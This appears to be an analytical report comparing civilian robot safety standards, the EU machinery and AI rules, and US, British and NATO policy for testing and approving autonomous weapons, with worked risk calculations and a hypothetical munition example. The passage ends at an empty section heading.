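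In the European Union's more formal arrangement, the law sets broad safety requirements, and European bodies adopt standards that describe how to meet them. A standard becomes legally "harmonised" only when the EU cites it in its Official Journal, according to a note in *naSRPS EN ISO 13482*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). If a maker follows a harmonised standard, its robot is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Other makers can sell their robots, but they have to justify their designs from scratch.

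Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that a testing company had certified the MR-1, its fast robot arm that works without a safety fence, to two international standards. The arm also carries the CE mark, which makers of most machinery apply themselves to declare that a product complies with EU law. The certificate is better evidence than the mark because an outside engineer checked the arm, but it does not show how many accidents the arm has had in use.

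### Nine documents compared

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of the documents below, including ISO/IEC TR 5469, which it publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). UL is an American safety organisation, and the IEEE is a professional body for engineers.

| Document | Scope | What the maker has to show | Learned software |
|---|---|---|---|
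| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Risk assessment, working protective functions, measured stopping distances | No heading of its own in the part on robots |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Risk assessment and safe design for contact with people | Covers harmful autonomous decisions, but has no special method for learned ones |
| ISO 13849-1 (2023) | Safety-related controls of machines | That each protective function meets its required grade | No specific requirements |
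| ISO 26262 (2018) | Electronics and software in road vehicles | That malfunctions do not create unreasonable risk | No specific method |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Vehicle functions that can cause harm without a fault | A search for unsafe conditions, and an acceptable remaining risk | Covers recognition errors |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles | A safety case that an independent assessor has examined | The safety case has to cover it |
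| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | An argument covering the AI's requirements, data, tests and use | Main subject |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in or around protective functions | Nothing, because it is guidance | Main subject |
| IEEE 7009 (2024) | Fail-safe design of autonomous systems | That the system fails safely, and how dependably | No separate treatment |

### Robots at work and at home

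Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot arm, and part 2 covers the finished installation, because an arm is not a complete machine until it has a tool and a task. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements and divided robots into two classes with different requirements for their protective functions. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains that engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not the robot by itself. Even a slow, weak arm might be dangerous if it holds a scalpel instead of a sponge.

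One way to let people near a moving arm is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. In simplified form, the required distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $t_r$ is the time the robot takes to react, $t_s$ is the time it then takes to stop, $v_r$ is its speed, $b$ is its braking distance and $m$ is a margin for measurement errors. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. The arm is moving at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops 0.4 seconds later, after travelling another 0.2 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres, $S$ is 1.3 metres. The maker has to measure the stopping time and distance by a method that the standard prescribes, so an inspector can check the most important numbers.

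The calculation starts when a sensor detects the person. Factories can make detection fairly dependable because a laser scanner can stop the arm whenever anything enters the zone, without recognising what it is. A delivery robot that stopped for every object would hardly move on a busy pavement, so its software has to distinguish people from lamp posts and predict where people will go. ISO 10218 avoids most of this difficulty by limiting its scope. According to ISO, the standard assumes a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults.

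The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, machines that physically assist people and machines that carry them. A revision widens the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use. ISO listed the revision in June 2026 as a final draft awaiting approval, and in September Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a buyer's guide, still described it as unpublished. However, the testing firm Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* advertised a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", so publication was probably close.

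The 2024 draft of the revision had no requirements for service robots taking part in road traffic (ISO, 2024). If the final text keeps that exclusion, the maker of a delivery robot could use the standard to assess a collision with a pedestrian's legs but would need something else to assess the risks of crossing a road.

Neither standard does much to establish whether a robot should carry out a particular instruction. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that ISO's robot standards test physical behaviour, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a system recognises when it should decline to act. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for her insulin, and the robot could kill her by handing it over, even while staying within every force limit. Their claim is too broad, because the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 does address harmful autonomous decisions in general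 terms, though it has no test for a case like this one. Eide and Holt work for a company that is proposing its own certification scheme, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

### Performance level d

ISO 13849-1 covers the controls that carry out protective functions, such as the circuit that stops a robot arm when someone opens a gate. Before designing a protective function, a maker has to specify what triggers it, what safe state it should produce and how quickly, what happens if the power fails, and which function takes priority if two conflict. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's statutory accident insurers, adds that designers now have to minimise workers' motives for bypassing the protection. The developers of Auto GCAS similarly worried that pilots would switch it off.

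The standard grades protective functions from performance level a, the least demanding, to e. At level d, a function may fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, which is the same range as the second of IEC 61508's four integrity levels. Suppose customers run 10,000 robots for 2,000 hours a year each, and every robot has one protective stop at level d. The limit allows up to

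$$10{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 20$$

dangerous failures a year. Level d extends down to one failure in ten million hours, so a stop at the better end of the range would fail only about twice a year across the fleet. A dangerous failure is the loss of the stop, not an injury. Someone gets hurt only if the robot needs to stop before anyone has noticed and repaired the fault.

More protective functions mean more possible failures. Mantis advertises 47 safety functions on its MR-1, all certified at level d. If the functions failed independently, each at close to the highest rate level d allows, 10,000 MR-1 arms could have up to 940 dangerous failures a year. The real number should be much lower, because functions often share components and makers rarely design up to the limit. Certifying each function separately does not give the failure rate of the whole robot.

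These figures exclude cases where working software fails to recognise a person. Suppose each of the 10,000 robots uses a camera and a neural network to detect people, and encounters one person an hour. The fleet would then have 20 million encounters a year. If the network misses one person in 10,000, the fleet will miss 2,000 people a year, even if every camera, processor and brake works perfectly. That is a hundred times the number of hardware failures that level d allows.

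Devitt and colleagues explain that at higher levels of risk, standards for safety controls require redundant controls that can detect faults. This redundancy does not help much when a neural network fails to recognize a person. Two processors can check each other for electrical faults, but if both run the same network on the same image, they will miss the same person, and because their outputs will match, the check will not detect the error.

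ISO 13849-1 deals with programming errors by requiring makers to specify, review and test safety software in stages. This works well for a rule such as "cut the power when the gate opens", because a reviewer can trace each line of code to the requirement, but a neural network that recognises people can't be checked this way. According to DGUV, the standard's software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A maker can still use a neural network for ordinary movements and leave the protective stop to a conventional circuit, much as in a Simplex design, but the problem remains when the stop itself depends on the network.

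### Cars and learned software

The car industry has gone furthest in separating faults from errors that occur when the equipment is working. ISO 26262, adapted from IEC 61508, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. A hazard that a driver can control by braking gets a lower grade, but the maker of a driverless car cannot count on that reduction.

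ISO 21448 covers cases where a car works as designed and still endangers someone. The Uber crash in Arizona is an example, because the car's sensors detected the pedestrian but its software predicted her path incorrectly. The maker must look for conditions that could cause such errors, then redesign the car or restrict where it can drive. The maker must also search for dangerous conditions nobody has thought of yet, and argue that few enough remain. The limits of testing described earlier also apply to that argument.

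UL 4600 has a wider scope because it covers the whole product and assumes that no human driver is ready to step in. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment. The safety case must address long lists of hazards and common mistakes, but the standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design. This flexibility suits new technology but leaves much to the assessor's judgement, so two competent assessors might disagree about the same car.

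ISO/PAS 8800 applies these ideas to learned software in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard. A maker has to define what the AI component should do, show that the training data are suitable, test the component and monitor it in use. For a pedestrian detector, that would include checking whether the training images contain enough children, wheelchair users and people in fog. Good data and careful testing should reduce the detector's errors, but they do not establish its error rate.

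ISO/IEC TR 5469 extends beyond cars, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. It discusses both AI used inside a protective function and conventional protective functions that supervise an AI-controlled machine. IEEE 7009 covers what happens after a failure, and includes ways to assess how dependably an autonomous system reaches a safe condition. The manufacturer still has to determine which condition is safe for its machine. The traditional choice, cutting power, is unsafe for a robot that balances on two legs because the robot can fall.

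### Why cutting the power is unsafe for a humanoid

An emergency stop on a factory arm normally removes power from the motors while brakes hold the joints. A humanoid stays upright by constantly making small corrections with its legs, so it falls if it loses power.

A rough calculation shows how serious this could be. If the robot topples like a rigid, uniform pole of height $L$, its head hits the floor at

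$$v = \sqrt{3gL},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. If it is leaning by 5 degrees when the power goes, it takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. A real humanoid's knees and hips might buckle, which would change the speed and direction of the fall. But anyone within arm's length could be under it, including the person who pressed the button.

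A better safe state might be kneeling or sitting, but the robot needs power and a working balance controller to get there. Its protective function therefore includes the motors, batteries, balance sensors and much of the software, which must all keep working during an emergency. If the balance controller is a neural network, the maker has to show that it is dependable enough for that function, but ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for doing so. The robot could also harm someone by kneeling on them, so the maker has to decide whether balancing or stopping takes priority.

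According to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. The standard for driverless industrial trucks applies only to vehicles that "remain stable in the absence of power" (BSI, *Driverless industrial trucks and their systems*).

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for factories and warehouses. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that its drafters chose this criterion because they could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and listed it as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. The drafters aim to publish the standard around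 May 2028, which Franklin considers fast.

The draft excludes homes, robots that a person steers continuously by remote control, and hazards specific to nuclear sites. Part 2, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will follow separately. Companies are already selling humanoids, about two years before Part 1 is due. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

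China is developing its own standards for humanoid robots. In early 2026, a government technical committee presented a national system of standards that involved more than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users, according to *КМГ*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. One of the system's six parts covers safety and ethics. In August, the industry ministry published a draft guideline that proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. The draft covers safety, terminology, interfaces, capability grades and identification codes, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

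The ministry counts more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half the world's total, so its choices could influence products sold elsewhere. But its target of 100 documents includes many kinds, and some may not address physical safety. For example, a specification for a common plug for robot hands would count towards the target but would not protect people from a falling robot.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

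From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the directive that has governed machine safety since 2009. Unlike the directive, it applies directly in member states rather than through their national laws. Manufacturers' basic duties remain much the same. They must assess the risks, meet the essential safety requirements, prepare technical documents and declare that the machine complies.

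The Regulation adds rules for machines that move around by themselves. Where relevant, they need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine, stop it remotely or move it to a safe position. The person must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera. These rules cover two of the conditions for effective supervision, awareness and a means of intervening, but they do not guarantee that the person will have time to react.

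The strictest new rules concern protective functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Makers cannot declare for themselves that such a function complies, even if they have followed every relevant standard. A notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a government, must assess it. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Makers must also ensure that the system records data on its safety-related decisions and that the data remain available for a year.

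The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers ordinary neural networks. A braking system that keeps learning in the warehouse is plainly self-evolving, but most makers train a network beforehand and then freeze it, so its behaviour changes only when they install an update. Counting frozen networks as self-evolving would send many more products to notified bodies, while excluding them would let a maker avoid the strictest assessment by freezing a network that still fails to detect people.

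Someone who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, takes on the maker's legal duties. But a change counts as substantial only if the original maker did not foresee or plan it and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk. A planned update can therefore fall outside the definition, even if it makes the old test results less relevant.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of duties. It classifies AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in certain products, and requires their makers to manage training data, cybersecurity and quality. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment moved machinery to a different section of the Act's list of products. Most of the high-risk duties therefore no longer apply directly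 to AI in machinery, and the European Commission has to add relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

This was a compromise. The European Parliament had wanted to exempt other regulated products, including toys and medical devices, because it thought a second set of rules would be costly duplication (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). Critics object that the second set of rules is gone before its replacement exists. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the period until the Commission's deadline in August 2028 a "two-year limbo". It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why.

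The complaint is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed rules on training data, which matter a great deal for a system that must recognise people. But the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other regulated products until August 2028, so they probably wouldn't have applied to machinery before then anyway. The gap will become more serious if the Commission is late or adopts weaker rules. The Regulation would require the missing record if the forklift's braking counted as self-evolving. But the maker keeps that record to show the authorities that the machine complies, so the driver and the worker's colleagues might still never see it.

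The Regulation will apply before ISO has finished its standard for balancing robots. Le Fil Robotique reports that no harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid. A maker can sell one in Europe, but can't rely on a harmonised standard for the presumption of compliance. The same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line and in a hotel, so a buyer has to decide where the robot will work before asking whether it complies.

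### The military exclusion

ISO defines its robotics committee's field as robotics "excluding toys and military applications". Part 1 of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) and part 2 (ISO, 2025) both exclude military and law-enforcement uses. According to ISO, a planned standard on requirements common to industrial and service robots also leaves out defence.

An army can still require its suppliers to meet civilian standards, which might be reasonable for a robot that moves crates in a depot. The methods for grading an emergency stop work equally well whoever owns the robot, but they are less useful for a loitering munition, which has no equivalent of a factory arm's protective stop. ISO 10218 also assumes that the employer can keep the public out and train everyone who enters, which nobody can do on a road in a war zone. The EU's rules offer no substitute, because the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons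 and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

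## Military rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons

Because the main civilian robot standards exclude weapons, armed forces write their own rules for testing and approving them. The most detailed public example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which sets out what developers have to show and which officials have to agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy allows the military to develop and use autonomous weapons.

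The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group, but according to Breaking Defense, it imposed no major new limits on developing these weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government says the meaning of "appropriate" is flexible and can differ between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. A person does not have to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so an officer who decides to launch a munition into a particular area may have exercised enough judgment. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a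 ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts for vehicles, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to say that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for input. Trained operators must be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour.

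These tests are meant to limit unintended engagements, which under the directive include unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Developers must "minimize" failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, since a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. That definition is reasonable, but the directive doesn't give a figure for what is acceptable and leaves a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A tester who has run 3,000 error-free trials can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000, but cannot tell from the directive whether that is low enough.

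After a weapon enters service, developers must keep testing it to check that changes have not damaged critical safety features. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of any new operating state, such as "searching" or "attacking". If an update let a munition go straight from searching to attacking without waiting for confirmation, the director could require testers to examine the whole system again. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon's algorithms quickly to correct faults. During a campaign, an army would have a strong reason to reprogram first and shorten the retesting.

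### An imagined munition in the flow chart

Some autonomous weapons need a senior review as well as ordinary testing. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A flow chart helps officials decide which weapons need the senior review.

Suppose a company makes a loitering munition for attacking military lorries. In the first version, an operator watches the video and selects a particular lorry, and the software steers the munition into it. This is semi-autonomous, so it needs testing but no senior review. The company then adds a mode for when jamming cuts the link, in which the munition searches 20 square kilometres and attacks any vehicle that its software classifies as a military lorry. Under the directive, selecting a target means choosing an individual target or a discrete group, such as a particular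 formation of tanks. Choosing a type of lorry does not qualify, so the munition is now an autonomous weapon.

Under the flow chart, the munition needs the senior review. No earlier approval covers it, and the military does not intend to use it only semi-autonomously. It also qualifies for none of the exemptions. It is not an operator-supervised system that protects a base, ship or crewed vehicle from sudden or massed attacks, it does not defend uncrewed vehicles, and it is not limited to non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a radar.

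Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, that test plans are adequate, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check that the controls and training have worked in demonstrations, that testers have assessed the munition under realistic conditions, and that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing requirements. A law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

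The company might avoid the review by changing how soldiers use the munition. A missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when its sensor switches on. An operator might spot a military lorry and launch the munition at the place where she expects it to be in two minutes. At 15 metres per second, the lorry could travel 1.8 kilometres in that time, and a bus could be where she expected the lorry. The software has to select a vehicle either way. The same munition could therefore need a senior review for one use and not for another. Commanders need approval to use a weapon outside its exemption, but they have to recognise when they are doing so.

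There is also some reason to doubt the defensive exemption. A supervised Patriot battery protecting a base would probably qualify, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests, but they do not get the extra scrutiny before they are fielded. The directive does not cover mines, which are among the simplest weapons that attack without a person choosing the target.

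### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

The directive requires developers to follow MIL-STD-882E for system safety. The standard's usual risk matrix uses a probability, which is hard to estimate for software and cannot be drawn from historical data. Engineers therefore grade how much control the software has instead.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely |
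| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but leaves time for intervention |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands, but independent safeguards can prevent a mishap |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that people use in decisions |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no role in safety |

Once the munition loses its link, its target recogniser is in the first category. Because a mistake could kill someone, the standard requires its most demanding treatment, in which engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. With a working link and enough time for a supervisor to intervene, the recogniser might move to the second category, but it would need the same treatment because a mistake could still kill someone. It is right to rely so little on a human supervisor here, because people perform poorly in experiments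 on supervision.

If the developer skips the required work, the standard rates the software's contribution to risk as High. A sufficiently senior official can still accept that risk, so a High rating does not by itself keep a weapon out of service.

Analysing code reveals little about a neural network, so most of the evidence about the recogniser must come from tests, which are limited in sample size and realism, as described earlier.

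### British and NATO policy

JSP 936, the British policy on dependable AI, dates from November 2024. It covers military AI in general, at every stage from planning and requirements through training and testing to use and review. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious upwards, if necessary to ministers. The policy applies alongside the Ministry of Defence's rules on safety cases.

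A British developer therefore has to argue that a weapon is acceptably safe for a stated use, while American reviewers confirm that it meets a list of conditions. An argument makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. For the munition, a safety case would have to explain why tests on a range in Wales are evidence of how it would perform on a road in another country, whereas an American reviewer could accept that the tests were "realistic" without writing down why. But outsiders rarely see a weapon's safety case or the record of its American review.

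| Rule | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, working controls, trained operators, legal review | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt |
| MIL-STD-882E | Hazard analysis, and software analysis and tests that match the software's control | A programme manager or, for higher risks, someone more senior |
| JSP 936 with a safety case | Ethical risk assessment, evidence from the whole life of the system, and a written argument | Defence officials, or ministers for the most serious ethical risks |

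None of these rules sets a maximum rate of mistaken attacks.

NATO appears to have no equivalent of the American senior review. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to principles such as lawfulness, reliability and traceability, and the alliance has separate guidance on the safety of software in munitions. Each member approves its own weapons, so two allies could examine the same munition and reach different decisions.

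### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review. Government lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects.

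The answer to the last question depends mainly on the soldier for a rifle, but on the recogniser for the imagined munition. The lawyers therefore need the recogniser's error rates in the places where the army will use the munition. An error rate measured on open steppe, where nearly every lorry is military, could be badly misleading in a town.

Article 36 does not require a state to publish the results of its weapons reviews, and the reviewers usually work for the government that wants the weapon. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because a published review might reveal which disguises fool the recogniser. But it also means outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers had adequate test data or understood it.

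A weapon that changes after approval is even harder to review. Suppose the developer retrains the recogniser every month because the enemy keeps changing its disguises. Testing each version in 3,000 representative trials would take 36,000 trials a year. If the recogniser kept learning during operations, the version used in an attack might differ from every version the lawyers had reviewed.

Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially from those already approved that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". The size of a software change is a poor guide, since a small adjustment to a neural network's weights could make the weapon attack buses.

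### The 2026 memorandum and the targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also calls for systems that are robust and controllable and that preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that Directive 3000.09 had never had a fixed revision cycle.

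The deadline fell in early September. No reliable public report of a revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be made public.

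NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg News, describes a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets, which the Pentagon quietly approved in April 2026. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas a person starts it in current practice. It adds that faster wars and enemy AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not provide those guidelines.

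The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any weapon, but the change it describes is large because a person who only monitors must notice an error and act in time. The Pentagon responded that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions, and an official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that Directive 3000.09 also maintains this. But the directive permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention if they meet its conditions. The official may have been describing current practice, which could change without violating the directive.

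Some critics think the definitions are the weak point. Tan (2026) argues for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS would treat a chain of targeting software as a weapon system itself. Under the current definitions, if one program finds a lorry, another assigns a missile to it, and an officer has ten seconds to confirm, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because the officer selected the target, even though software did nearly everything else.

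Bad data can also cause errors at every step of such a chain. In the war against Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school that was listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A weapon that passed every test in the directive could still hit the school if its operators selected it as the target.

### The Coons–Reed bill

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June. It would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defence secretary could no longer remove those requirements by revising the directive. It would also ban using AI to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and using lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment.

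The bill sorts weapons into two levels: those whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and those whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk. One under secretary would verify that a weapon meets the conditions before development and again before fielding, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the second time. The directive requires three officials to approve at each stage. Each verification under the bill would last three years, so officials would have to re-examine weapons they had already approved.

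In other ways the bill is weaker than the directive. The directive exempts some defensive weapons only from the senior review. The bill would also exclude similar weapons from its testing duties and its human-judgment rule, although the directive could still apply to them. The bill would treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified. Read literally, this could allow a series of updates, each similar to the one before, to produce a weapon very different from the original. The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review for more than a year during a conflict, when new versions are likely to appear fastest.

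Another exception would allow a weapon to operate without continuous human monitoring if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. Like Arkin's proposal to compare robots with soldiers, this exception requires failure rates that can be compared, which armed forces rarely have.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of the bill in its draft of the annual defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could begin to provide the missing data on how often such weapons fail. The draft is not law, however, and the final act may differ.

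### The argument over speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that slow approval leads to lost lives and lost wars. He says in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". In September 2026, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should have its first operational capability by October 2027.

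MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that, according to the project's leaders, the military will choose which systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. Combat is a more realistic test than any range because the enemy is real. But it produces evidence only after the weapon has put people at risk, and a record of destroyed vehicles will not include mistaken strikes that nobody investigated.

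A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September sets out a faster approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials will issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

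Delaying a weapon for more testing can lead to deaths that the weapon would have prevented. If a new interceptor would prevent two deaths a month at a base under attack, three more months of testing would lead to six deaths. The testing would be worthwhile only if it was likely to prevent more harm than that. But to make this comparison, a commander needs to know how often the interceptor hits the wrong aircraft, and a shorter test gives a worse estimate. Reusing another service's safety review makes sense only if the use is the same. An interceptor that is safe over a desert base may drop debris on houses near a city airport.

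Critics doubt that the Pentagon has enough people to do the checking. Its 2027 budget request would cut funding for the operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate draft would give the office more work. The draft also proposes a robotics command with its own authority to run operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would know the weapons well, but it would also be testing equipment that it exists to promote.

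In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is so small that, even if it was random, the true share of projects with uncertain monitoring could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The staffing figures are more worrying, because the division that helps teams apply the principles could hire 10 people but had filled only three of the posts by February.

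Michael Horowitz worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments. He told NOTUS that he is not very worried about an update to the directive because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to reject weapons that might attack their own troops, but less reason to reject one that destroys many enemy lorries and occasionally a civilian bus. Senator Ruben Gallego, a critic of the administration's haste, fears that removing people from decisions to kill will make it easier to go to war, and even a perfectly reliable weapon might increase that danger.

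### The November 2026 conference

In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to spend two more years working out proposals for rules but did not decide whether the result will be legally binding.

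Nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. Far fewer, roughly 30 by the Congressional Research Service's count, support a complete ban, since a country can want limits on autonomous weapons without wanting to give them all up. The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year. It wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and allow their use only against military objectives. The imagined munition might be legal under such a treaty if it attacked only empty lorries, but a military lorry usually has a driver, so negotiators would have to decide whether attacking the vehicle also counts as attacking the driver.

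The United States, Russia and Israel opposed quick adoption of binding rules. Russia has long said that existing law is enough. The United States says that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. It has promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Such a declaration could encourage states to test their weapons more carefully, but a government could ignore it without breaking the law.

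The convention works by consensus, so any one of these countries can still block a binding agreement two years from now. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as a group of states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined the landmine treaty.

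## Gaps found by surveys and expert reviews

Diplomats negotiating rules for autonomous weapons and engineers writing standards for civilian robots both need to know which safety problems remain unsolved. A single experiment or accident may reveal a problem that affects only one machine. To find problems that many machines share, researchers have surveyed the literature, tried assurance methods on test vehicles and asked regulators what evidence they want.

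### Five reviews of civilian robots

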